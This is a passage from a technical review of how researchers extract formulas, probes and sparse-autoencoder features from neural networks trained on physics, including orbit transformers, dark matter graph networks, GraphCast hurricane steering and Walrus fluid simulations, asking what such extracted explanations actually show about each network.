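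A search can also fail because it lacks inputs that the network used. SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, a tutorial that reproduces the graph network experiment, gives the search the separations, distance, charges and masses, but not the velocities that the edge model also receives. If a standard network includes a neighbour's velocity in its messages, as in the example above, no formula built from the search's inputs can fit those messages well.

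*Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) shows how much a formula search can depend on its inputs. Its network learned an energy that depends on the positions of three particles at once. As a control, the researchers ran PySR on the exact energy before drawing any conclusion about the network. Given the three distances and the cosines of the angles, PySR recovered the formula exactly. With the distances alone, it reached an R² of only about 0.4 against the exact energy. The error measure also mattered, because under squared error the closest encounters dominated the search and the fit was useless. In the graph network studies, the bottleneck acts as a partial control, since it shows that the inputs are sufficient when a component contains the force and little else.

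Whether the search succeeds can also depend on the program used and how long it runs. For the KL version with springs in three dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues give 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which they found with an older program, eureqa, as an example of failure. The formula lacks the factor that makes the force zero at the spring's natural length. In their results table, which they made with PySR, they list the same case as a success.

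One of the printed failures hints at what the standard network may be doing. For the 1/r force in three dimensions, the search returned

(0.041 + c·m₂)/r, where c is 0.021 if Δz is positive and 0.067 otherwise.

The formula includes the sender's mass and falls off correctly with distance, but it has only a switch between two values where the direction should be. Tan and colleagues describe how such fragments could arise. Without suitable constraints, a network may distribute one function over several components in an entangled, piecewise way. The network would still compute the force by combining many such pieces, but no single piece would look like a force law.

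The messages may also contain no forces at all, if the edge model only forwards each neighbour's properties. In the 2019 experiments, networks with wide messages had trouble when bodies were added, which suggests that this happens at least some of the time. A linear probe on all 100 components would help to tell the cases apart. It would find the force in the example with w₁ and w₂, but would probably do badly on a message that only listed positions and masses. Neither study's tables include such a probe, so the standard network's failures could mean either that the force is hard to see or that the messages do not contain it.

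### Where formulas do come out

According to Tan and colleagues, a compact internal representation helps the method work because the number of candidate formulas grows so quickly with the number of inputs that a search soon becomes impractical. They think the architecture also has to make each component learn a distinct function, as a suitably constrained graph network does by separating pairwise interactions from the update of each particle.

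Cranmer and colleagues tried the search without any such separation, on the raw data for six bodies under a 1/r² force. It converged on an expression for one body's acceleration that fitted badly and made no physical sense. Results were little better for transformers, a general-purpose type of network with no built-in pairwise force. Tan and colleagues report that when transformers were trained on planetary orbits, formulas fitted to their predictions implied different force laws for different samples. For components too complicated for a single formula, they suggest fitting one near a particular input. Such a formula may describe the network's behaviour near that input, but it lacks a bottleneck's guarantee, which covers every input.

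Researchers who want equations have mostly kept the bottleneck. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) limits messages to one or two components before searching them for the terms of a differential equation. A review, *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), likewise attributes readable laws to combining message passing with a limit on message dimension.

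The best-known success on real observations used even more built-in physics. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of positions and velocities for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network was not given the bodies' masses and instead learned one number for each body along with its weights.

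The edge function turned the displacement between two bodies into a vector of three numbers. The program used the same vector with its sign reversed for the other body, which built Newton's third law into the architecture. It then added up the vectors arriving at each body and divided the sum by that body's adjustable number, which built in the second law. During training, the researchers rotated the whole system at random so that the network would not depend on the plane in which the planets orbit.

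Symbolic regression on 500 samples of the edge function then returned Newton's law of gravitation:

F = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³

The formula contains both masses, whereas the formulas from the simulated particles lacked the receiver's mass. Newton's third law explains the difference. Two bodies give each other equal and opposite accelerations only if their masses are equal, so an edge function with equal and opposite outputs must output forces rather than accelerations to predict the motion.

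The adjustable numbers matched the true masses with a mean error of 9.1%. The error fell to 1.6% after Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge function with the formula and refitted the masses. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly pull on any other body in the data, such as Venus or Saturn's small moon Phoebe. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so the observations barely constrain the numbers for these bodies, and the architecture, more than the data, justifies calling those numbers masses.

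Lemos and colleagues state that they could rediscover the law only because of these built-in assumptions. Their network has three output components, a fixed rule for combining them and a requirement that every force have an equal and opposite reaction, so it is more tightly constrained than the bottlenecked networks in the simulations. Its success is good evidence that formulas can be read from constrained networks trained on real data, but little evidence about unconstrained ones. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's orbits drifted from the observed ones after several months, while the formula with refitted masses was as accurate over three years as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

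## When the formula and the network disagree, what does the formula describe?

Lemos and colleagues' formula kept matching the observed planets after the network it came from had stopped matching them. This makes it a good law of gravitation, but it also means that the formula no longer described the network.

### A formula that outperformed its network

The dark matter study by Cranmer and colleagues puts numbers on this conflict. They took 215,854 halos, or clumps of dark matter, from a simulation of the Universe and trained a graph network to predict each halo's overdensity δ. This is the amount by which the density of matter around the halo exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. The network receives the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and of all its neighbours within about 150 million light years. Since the L1 penalty had left only one active message component,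 two formulas were enough, one for that component and one for the node model. Together they give

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. The fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's weight falls sharply around the distance at which the two terms in the lower denominator are equal. A neighbour 20% closer than that counts at 99% of full weight, and one 20% farther away counts at 2%. The sum is therefore close to the total mass inside a sphere. A formula designed by hand also adds up the mass inside a sphere, but it multiplies the total by a term that grows with the halo's own mass, whereas the new formula divides by such a term. The new formula's mean error is 0.088, against 0.121 for the hand-designed one.

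Cranmer and colleagues then removed every halo with δ above 1, a fifth of the data, and trained a new network on the rest. They extracted a formula of the same form from it and tested both on the dense halos they had held out. These are the mean absolute errors:

| | Training halos | Held-out dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error more than doubles on the dense halos, while the formula's rises by a tenth. All four numbers measure distance from the simulation, but they also limit how close the formula can be to the network. If the network is off by 0.142 on average and the formula by 0.0892, the two must differ by at least 0.142 − 0.0892, or about 0.053, on average. A perfect formula would differ from the network by the full 0.142, so the more accurate the formula is where the network fails, the less it describes the network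 there.

Part of the difference comes from the constants. Cranmer and colleagues refitted them to the simulated overdensities of the training halos because each earlier round of fitting had added some error, so only the formula's shape comes from the network. The original constants would have described the network more accurately, but even with them the formula would probably have differed from the network on dense halos. This is because a ReLU network extrapolates in straight lines outside its training range, while a formula's extrapolation depends on its algebraic form.

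Including or excluding the dense halos changes none of the refitted constants by more than about 5%. This stability suggests that the formula captures a regularity that holds at all densities in the simulation, but gives no evidence about how the network treats a dense halo.

A hard bottleneck of one component would have guaranteed that neighbours affect the prediction only through one summed number. That guarantee is more limited, but it would have held for the dense halos too. A formula for that number describes the network only where someone has checked the fit.

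### Five formulas from one transformer

In the dark matter study, the formula was better than the network. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a network that predicted very well but yielded no sensible formula. Their paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, is the work on planetary orbits that Tan and colleagues cite. The network, a transformer with 109 million weights, predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. Vafa and colleagues trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, recording the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals and sorting each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of that from repeating the last known position.

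To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to output the size of the gravitational force on a planet. The new training data covered 9,000 systems of one star and one planet, plus two moments from each of 1,000 test systems. They then ran PySR on the fine-tuned network's outputs for the test systems, with the two masses and the distance as inputs. They repeated this for five random samples of 1,000 points each, which they called galaxies.

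| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample, but the formulas support a weaker claim, that the outputs do not follow Newton's law closely enough for the formula search to find it. Three of the formulas leave out distance and take the cosine of a number between −1 and 1, so their values always lie between 0.54 and 1. Yet the simulated orbits range in size from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which changes 1/r² by a factor of nearly 20,000. All five samples also come from the same fine-tuned network and the same pool of test systems.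 One network computes one function, so five unrelated formulas are more likely to be poor summaries of that function than separate laws.

A control experiment confirmed that the search itself could find the law. Vafa and colleagues built an "oracle" that receives the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For each new case, it looks up the two most similar cases in its training data and predicts from their forces. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's outputs in all five samples.

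The oracle stores examples and looks them up, without ever multiplying two masses or dividing by a squared distance. The search still returned m₁m₂/r² because the stored examples obey that law. This has an implication that Vafa and colleagues do not draw. Recovering the right formula from a network's outputs would not have shown that the network computes forces by that formula, nor does recovering the wrong one show that forces are absent inside it.

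Fine-tuning further removes the test from the original network, because it changes the weights and trains the network to produce a number it never had to produce before. Vafa and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to know what the network tends to learn from a few examples, and they point out that a probe cannot show which of several decodable variables a network uses. Their result is good evidence that the network adapts badly to a task that Newtonian mechanics would make easy, but it doesn't show what the network originally used to predict orbits.

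Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment with a transformer of the same size, but left its weights unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the forces predicted by the probe had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. A formula search on the probe's outputs returned 1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on distance and the star's mass.

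Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star has the mass of the Sun. Such data could explain a separate test in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the Solar System and it predicted force directions poorly. It does not explain the five formulas, because the stars in that experiment had between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's mass.

The recovered 1/r² is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Internò and colleagues had fitted the probe to true Newtonian forces. Any probe that fitted well would give outputs resembling Newton's law, much as the oracle did. The comparison with raw inputs is more informative, since it suggests that the network had partly computed the force. That makes force a decodable variable in the original transformer, but the test changes nothing inside the network, so it cannot show whether the predicted orbits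 depend on that variable.

### Newton's method or Kepler's

A network can predict an orbit without calculating forces. It could fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue the curve, much as Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for both curve fitting and force calculation in transformers.

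Liu and colleagues first replaced the binned coordinates of the earlier design with continuous ones. A transformer that receives binned coordinates starts with an unrelated random vector for each bin and has to learn from examples which bins lie next to each other. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this inaccurately would struggle to work out distances, and therefore forces. Liu and colleagues also added noise to the past positions during training to stop small errors from building up.

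They then varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can see. Newtonian mechanics needs only two. If a is the planet's acceleration and Δt is a short time step, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

so the last two positions and the current acceleration give the next position. Fitting an ellipse to noisy positions, on the other hand, works better with a long history. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force (its size and its two components) and for the ellipse (the lengths of its axes, and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation). The approximate R² values were:

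| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long context also made more accurate predictions, so someone choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the one that represents force less precisely.

These measurements do not establish that the networks use the decoded variables to predict orbits. Liu and colleagues fitted probes to activations throughout each network and reported the best result for each variable, but did not change any activation to see whether the predicted orbit changed. The names "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" also reflect a difference of degree, since both variables can be decoded fairly well from both networks.

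There is a further reason for caution about the force. The equation above can be rearranged as

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

which is a linear combination of the network's two inputs and its correct output. If the activations contain these three positions, a linear probe can assemble the components of the force even if the network never does. For a circular orbit of radius 1 and the study's time step of 0.2, the approximation is only 0.3% off. It is much worse when a planet passes close to the star, and it cannot account for the size of the force, which is not linear in the positions. So the results do favour something like a force calculation in the short-context network. Swapping the force between two runs, as Liao and Cao did with a pendulum's energy, would be a more direct test, but the components could still give a false positive for the same algebraic reason.

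The short context acts as a bottleneck in time. Positions before that context cannot affect the output, so for any input, the network cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit. But this does not force it to use Newton's method, because every star in the study has the same mass, so two positions a known time apart are in principle enough to work out the ellipse.

More recent work on the orbit transformer also finds that forecasts and forces do not always improve together. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained several variants and fine-tuned each to predict forces from 25 labelled points per orbit. The variant with the most accurate force directions had a mean squared error of 0.140 in its orbit forecasts. Another variant, which received the relative positions and motions of pairs of bodies, forecast better, with an error of 0.063.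 On very elongated orbits and longer forecasts, however, the variant with the better force directions also forecast better. The force results come from a single training run per variant, so they only hint that readable forces go with better performance on unfamiliar orbits.

### Simplified models on new data

Some other surrogates also disagree with their networks on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first published in 2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied small transformers trained on sequences of brackets. The sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the network had to predict the right closing bracket. It found the most recent bracket still open by comparing vectors computed for each position.

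Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most on training data. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On arrangements absent from the training data, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Judging the network by this surrogate would therefore have underestimated how well it generalises.

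A different simplification had the opposite fault of doing slightly better than the original network in one case. Networks trained on this task give almost all their attention to the most recent bracket still open. Friedman and colleagues removed the remaining attention, so that the network attended only to the position with the highest score. This version matched the original on every test except sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where it improved on the original much as the dark matter formula did on dense halos.

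The likely cause of the underestimates could affect any surrogate fitted to a sample of activations. A direction that varies little on familiar data contributes little to the fitting error, so the surrogate can drop it and fit almost as well. The network may still depend on that direction on unusual inputs. In the bracket models, the simplified vectors seemed to keep coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lose finer ones.

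The size of the gap depends on the task. Friedman and colleagues also trained somewhat larger transformers on functions written in the programming language Java. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages, but about as often as usual on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for predictions that require precise copying. Simplifying one component that copies earlier names cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. Because the models were all small and the researchers simplified one component at a time, these figures are weak evidence of how large the gap would be in a weather model.

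A surrogate can also miss important parts of a network's behavior on familiar data. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fits linear surrogates to the predictions of neural networks. It reports that surrogates with high output fidelity can lose the network's gains over simpler models, and that several did substantially worse than linear models fitted directly to the data. Suppose, for example, that a network accounts for 90% of the variation in the data, the best linear model accounts for 86%, and the network's errors are unrelated to its inputs. The best linear surrogate then accounts for 0.86/0.90, or about 96%, of the variation in the network's outputs, but it predicts the data no better than the linear model.

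### Discovering a law or explaining a network

A physicist who wants a law may not care whether the network used it. On this view, Cranmer and colleagues needed the network only to split the problem into parts small enough to search. Physicists can then discard the network and test the formula against nature. The formula's disagreement with the network on dense halos then counts in its favour.

This is a good reply if the goal is discovery, but it means that the formula needs its own evidence, because coming from an accurate network does not make it true. The dense halos came from the same simulation as the training halos, so they are a weaker test than a new simulation or a survey of real galaxies. A formula can also predict well by using a proxy for the relevant variable. When Cranmer and colleagues withheld the masses, they obtained a similar formula that used speeds instead. Its error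 was 0.120, about the same as the error of the hand-designed formula, which does use masses. They suggest that speed serves as a proxy for mass because heavier halos pull surrounding matter in faster.

Even a physicist interested only in the law might have a reason to return to the network, because its error on the training halos was lower than the formula's (0.063 versus 0.081). The network may have memorised chance features of those halos or learned a real pattern that the formula lacks, and refitting constants to the simulation cannot show which.

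Someone who relies on the network itself, such as a forecaster using a weather model, needs an explanation that covers the network's mistakes too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler surrogate for answering a chosen set of causal questions about a network, such as what it would output if an internal activation were set to a given value. To build such a surrogate, researchers should fit the formula's constants to the network's outputs and include inputs on which the network does badly. A formula faithful to the dark matter network would have to be wrong about dense halos by about 0.142 on average, and in the same direction as the network for each halo.

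## What do sparse dictionaries show about the variables that weather and fluid models use?

Weather and turbulent flow can't be reduced to a single force between pairs of objects, so researchers studying the internals of large models of them have used sparse autoencoders instead of formulas. A feature that matches a physical variable may still have no effect on the forecast, or may be only one of several parts of the network that represent the variable.

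### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It is a graph network like the ones that model particles, but much larger. It spreads 40,962 nodes over the globe, keeps a vector of 512 activations at each, and updates these vectors in 16 layers of message passing. In each layer, a node's summed messages become a correction to its vector. The messages also have 512 components, so they are not a bottleneck.

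In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) ran GraphCast on four decades of weather records and fitted sparse autoencoders to the node vectors at layer 8, halfway through the network. Their main dictionary has 4,096 features. The encoder keeps the 32 strongest features at each node and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising large feature strengths.

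To look for features that match tropical cyclones, they used maps on which people had marked storms. For each feature, they fitted a probe that predicts from that feature's strength alone whether a node lies inside a cyclone. They scored the predictions with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged nodes that lie in a cyclone and the share of cyclone nodes that get flagged. The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48, while the best single unit of the network scored 0.01. Since only about one node in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, 0.48 is a good score, but it is far from a perfect match. A feature would get the same score if it flagged half of all cyclone nodes and 46% of the nodes it flagged were in a cyclone.

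The dictionary's advantage over single units depends on the phenomenon. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single unit already scores 0.30, close to what the dictionaries achieve. For blocking, when a weather system stays in place for days, no feature in any dictionary scores above 0.1. Single units are an easy baseline to beat. A linear probe on all 512 activations might locate cyclones just as well, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.01 shows only that the dictionary gathers scattered information into one feature.

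MacMillan and Ouellette also fitted a dictionary to a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Many of its features still followed the daily and yearly cycles, because the input weather data follows them. The trained network's features looked more like weather patterns, while the untrained network's mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, but they made this comparison by eye.

The untrained copy is a reason for caution about two features in the trained network that rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, even though GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice, but they acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. GraphCast does receive the time of year and each node's position, so a feature that only followed the polar seasons would also track the ice.

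### Strengthening Hurricane Ida

To find out whether feature 3243 affects forecasts, MacMillan and Ouellette scaled it while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida. They started from 28 August 2021, when the storm was beginning to intensify rapidly, and ran the model for 40 steps, or ten days. At every step they changed each node's vector v at layer 8 to

v_new = v + γ z w

where z is the feature's strength at that node, w is its direction in the dictionary, and γ sets the size of the edit. Everything else in v stayed the same, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. With γ = 0.1, for example, the feature becomes 10% stronger wherever it is active, and nodes where it is inactive don't change.

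They tried values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5. Higher values strengthened the winds and lowered the pressure at the storm's centre. Ida kept roughly its usual path and died out over land at every setting except γ = 0.5, which produced a physically implausible runaway storm. This is probably because GraphCast uses each forecast as the input to the next step, so the effects of 40 edits can build up. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

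The next question was whether the altered storms still obeyed the laws of physics. MacMillan and Ouellette checked that air flowing together horizontally also moved up or down as conservation of mass requires, and that pressure fell with height at the rate set by the weight of the air (hydrostatic balance). Both conditions largely held. They also checked the balance of forces around the eye of the storm:

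g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f v

Here v is the speed of the wind circling the eye, r is the distance from the eye, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f represents the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward push on the circling air. At Ida's latitude, 50 kilometres from the eye, raising the wind from 50 to 60 metres per second requires a pressure slope about 43% steeper. The edited storms stayed close to this balance for moderate values of γ, which would be unlikely if the edit changed wind and pressure independently.

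This is impressive for an edit along one of 512 directions, but the balance might not come from the feature. The eight layers and decoder after layer 8 may turn any disturbed state back into a plausible one. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility, which they call self-repair, and leave it to future research.

More recent work makes self-repair more plausible. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, trained a linear map for each layer of GraphCast and two other weather models so that each model's own decoder could turn that layer's vectors into weather maps. Large-scale winds and pressures were in balance at every depth, while smaller-scale ones came closer to balance with each layer. If later layers normally balance wind and pressure, they could also do so after an edit, and the checks on Ida would then mostly measure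 those layers' corrections.

MacMillan and Ouellette also mention that a supposed hurricane feature might only detect strong rotation. The Ida runs don't rule this out, because strengthening the rotation would also strengthen a hurricane. A useful control would push the vectors equally far in a random direction and measure how much Ida changes. Research on video generators has begun to use controls. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), pushing activations along a probe's direction made a ball roll right instead of left far more often than the control did.

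### Other carriers of the same storm

Information about a cyclone can bypass feature 3243, because GraphCast also keeps a vector of 512 activations on each of the 327,660 connections between its nodes and passes these vectors from layer to layer. MacMillan and Ouellette left them out of the dictionary, partly because storing them would have taken about ten times as much space, and they note that a fuller account would include them. Since there are eight connections for every node, the dictionary covers only about a ninth of the numbers that pass from layer 8 to layer 9. The decoder never reads the connection vectors, as Beylich and colleagues point out, but the eight remaining layers do, and they can copy information from these vectors into the nodes.

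Information about the hurricane can also reach the forecast without passing through the layers, because GraphCast predicts only how the weather will change over six hours and adds this change to the current weather. If the predicted change were zero everywhere, the forecast would still contain the hurricane in its old position.

Even within the node vectors, which feature best matches cyclones depends partly on chance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five dictionaries on layer 8 with the same settings but different random starts, and tested them on 205 cyclones. They scored each feature by F1, which measures the overlap between a storm's area and the nodes where the feature is active. The best feature's median score ranged from 0.345 in one dictionary to 0.512 in another, and its lead over the second-best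 feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. The same network therefore appears to yield one dictionary with a clear cyclone feature and another with two near-equal candidates.

The general pattern was more stable. In all five dictionaries, a storm's position, intensity and pressure pattern each corresponded to several features, and some features corresponded to both position and pressure. In the second half of the network, the best position feature matched the storm's position six hours later more closely than its current position, as expected if GraphCast builds up its forecast gradually. But Liu and colleagues stress that a match between a feature and a storm property doesn't establish that GraphCast uses the feature.

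The case study of Hurricane Dorian (2019) also suggests that no single feature carries all of GraphCast's information about a hurricane. The best-matching feature was weak while the storm was forming, overlapped closely with it at its peak (F1 of 0.846), and faded before the storm ended. If GraphCast forecast the storm well in its early stage, this feature contributed little to that forecast.

Which variables a dictionary reveals also depends on its form. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, fitted two kinds to SONNY, a small weather transformer. In a standard dictionary, the feature that best matched the European heatwave of June 2019 was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. A dictionary that learns a separate response curve for each feature contained a feature centred on western Europe. Both kinds had a feature within 3 degrees of Typhoon Mangkhut. The heatwave result shows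 that failing to find a variable in a dictionary is poor evidence that the network lacks it. Cheon could also shift temperature forecasts by up to 3°C by steering individual features.

### Correlation and steering in Walrus

Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation, from ordinary fluids to exploding stars. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) fitted a dictionary of 22,528 features to its middle block (a block is a group of layers). They tested the dictionary on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and may roll up into vortices. They used enstrophy, the squared local rotation rate summed over the whole flow, as a physical measure for comparison.

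Rosenfeld and Sonnewald added up each feature's strength over the whole flow at every time step of one simulation, then correlated the totals with the enstrophy. The best feature had a correlation of 0.85. They shuffled the enstrophy values in time to estimate what chance would produce, which gave a significance threshold of 0.30. More than 2,000 features, about a tenth of the total, passed it. As they conclude, correlation with enstrophy does little to single out the features that matter.

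The threshold may also be too lenient. Enstrophy tends to fall over time in these flows because friction removes more of it than the motion creates. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. Any feature that fades steadily over the simulation would therefore score close to 1, whatever it represents. Shuffling destroys the trend and so can't show how many features pass because of it.

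Maps of where the features were active did not yield a stable interpretation either. At time step 15, early in the flow, the same features were active in strikingly similar regions of two simulations with different viscosities. One feature was active in the layers of fluid moving one way, and another in the layers between them. The resemblance disappeared by later time steps, and a feature's role could change completely from one step to the next. In a third simulation, even the top features formed no clear pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not tell whether the cause was Walrus, the dictionary or the choice of a single layer. They made no interventions, so their study can't show whether any of these features affects the output.

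An earlier study of the same model did intervene, but without a dictionary. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, ran Walrus on one group of shear flows with vortices and another group without. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted:

Δ = mean(with vortices) − mean(without vortices)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the activations during new runs and rescaled the result to its original length. Subtracting Δ smoothed out existing vortices. However, the edit might only have set the changes that Walrus predicts to zero, which would also keep a smooth flow smooth. Fear and colleagues therefore tried the reverse, and adding Δ to a smooth flow produced vortices. Directions built in the same way increased or reduced the mixing of fluids, and sped up or slowed down a simulation.

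Some of these directions also worked in other physical systems. The vortex direction from shear flow strengthened the circulation in a fluid heated from below and added swirls along the shock fronts of a gas. It also turned moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid vortices. The speed direction made shock fronts in the gas travel faster, but it also added swirls.

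Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus simulates altered physics or just changes the picture to look more like vortices. The second explanation is plausible because they added Δ after the last of the 40 blocks, just before the decoder turns activations into flow fields. In its full form, Δ has a separate vector for every location, so it contains something like an average picture of a vortex, which the decoder could draw directly. Negative steering with this version inverted the pressure field when it should have flattened it, which fits adding a picture better than changing a physical variable.

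For transfer between systems, Fear and colleagues also averaged Δ over all locations, so that every point received the same push. The averaged Δ has no spatial pattern, so any swirl that forms at a shock front must depend on what the network already represents there. This makes it better evidence for a general notion of rotation than the full version. In smooth shear flow, however, it produced a smaller, less well-formed vortex than the full version, even at more than three times the strength. Flows that were further from forming vortices on their own needed stronger pushes, and strong pushes made the pressure and velocity fields distorted and unphysical.

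These results are compatible with Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's because the two studies edited or measured different blocks, and because a direction can steer the output even if no single dictionary feature aligns with it.

### Edits just before the output

The clearest quantitative results come from quantum physics. A neural quantum state is a network that computes the wavefunction of many interacting particles. Given an arrangement of spins, each pointing up or down, it returns a complex number whose squared magnitude is the probability of that arrangement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States*, Qi and Earls (2026) trained small transformers to find the lowest-energy state of a chain of 40 spins, using only the energy as the training signal. They then fitted a dictionary of 256 features to the last layer's 64 activations.

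One feature correlated at 0.99 with the magnetisation, the average direction of the spins. In a more ordered phase of the same system, another correlated at −0.97 with the agreement between spins half a chain apart. In an untrained network, the best correlation with magnetisation was 0.16, so training created the match. When Qi and Earls scaled one of these features, the matching quantity changed smoothly, while the energy changed by less than 0.02%. They do not claim that each quantity has just one feature.

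However, only a linear map and a normalisation separate the last layer from the probabilities. *PhysSAE* (2026), which examines networks trained to satisfy differential equations, gives the general formula for outputs that are linear in the activations. The effect of deleting a feature is exactly its strength multiplied by the projection of its direction onto the output weights, so one can calculate it without running the experiment. Steering magnetisation in the last layer is close to this case, because raising the score for "up" at each spin raises the magnetisation almost by definition. The same algebra produces the false positive for momentum in a network that outputs velocities. Steering the agreement between distant spins is more informative, because that agreement is not a simple sum over spins.

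Almost any small edit would have kept the energy nearly steady, so the steady energy is weaker evidence than it looks for Qi and Earls's view that the edit affects only the target quantity. Training had already brought the network close to the lowest-energy state, where changing the wavefunction by a fraction ε raises the energy only in proportion to ε².

### When the wrong edit fails

A failed edit doesn't prove much either, as a study of flow past a cylinder illustrates. The cylinder sheds vortices from alternate sides in a regular rhythm. A graph network can predict the right vortices but gradually fall behind or run ahead of the real flow. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) edited the network's activations, without retraining it, to try to shift the timing of the predicted vortices by eight frames, about a third of a cycle.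 Their dictionary rewrites each node's 128 activations as 1,024 features.

They looked for pairs of features that oscillate at the same rate but a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine. Rotating such a pair through an angle φ turns A cos θ and A sin θ into A cos(θ + φ) and A sin(θ + φ), which shifts the oscillation in time without changing its size. For comparison, they rotated pairs of principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and pairs of raw activations. They also tried three standard edits on individual dictionary features. The table shows how much of the squared error in the horizontal velocity each edit removed. Negative numbers mean the error grew.

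| Edit | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Rotating pairs of dictionary features | 26.1% |
| Rotating pairs of principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotating pairs of raw activations | 4.1% |
| Adding a constant to features | 0.0% |
| Scaling features | −118.6% |
| Fixing features at a constant | −494.1% |

Scaling worked for hurricane strength but made the timing of these vortices much worse. Someone who had tried only the three standard edits might have concluded that the network doesn't use these features for timing.

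Still, the best result is modest, because the error left after the correction was about as large as the target velocities. Hu and colleagues tested only one flow and one shift, and they chose the best settings on the same simulation they used for the final scores. The −118.6% for scaling may partly reflect a poor search, since they optimised the scale factors and factors of 1 would have left the error roughly unchanged.

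An edit can also fail because the network spreads the variable over many activation directions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) edited activations to change objects' direction of motion, then measured the result with a separately trained probe. Editing one to five activation directions left an average error of more than 50 degrees. Editing about 20 reduced it to 12 degrees.

### Influence and reliance

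Steering shows that a direction can influence the output. Whether the network normally relies on that direction is a separate matter, as a small example makes clear. Suppose that a network predicts a storm's wind from two activations by

wind = b + max(0, a − 5)

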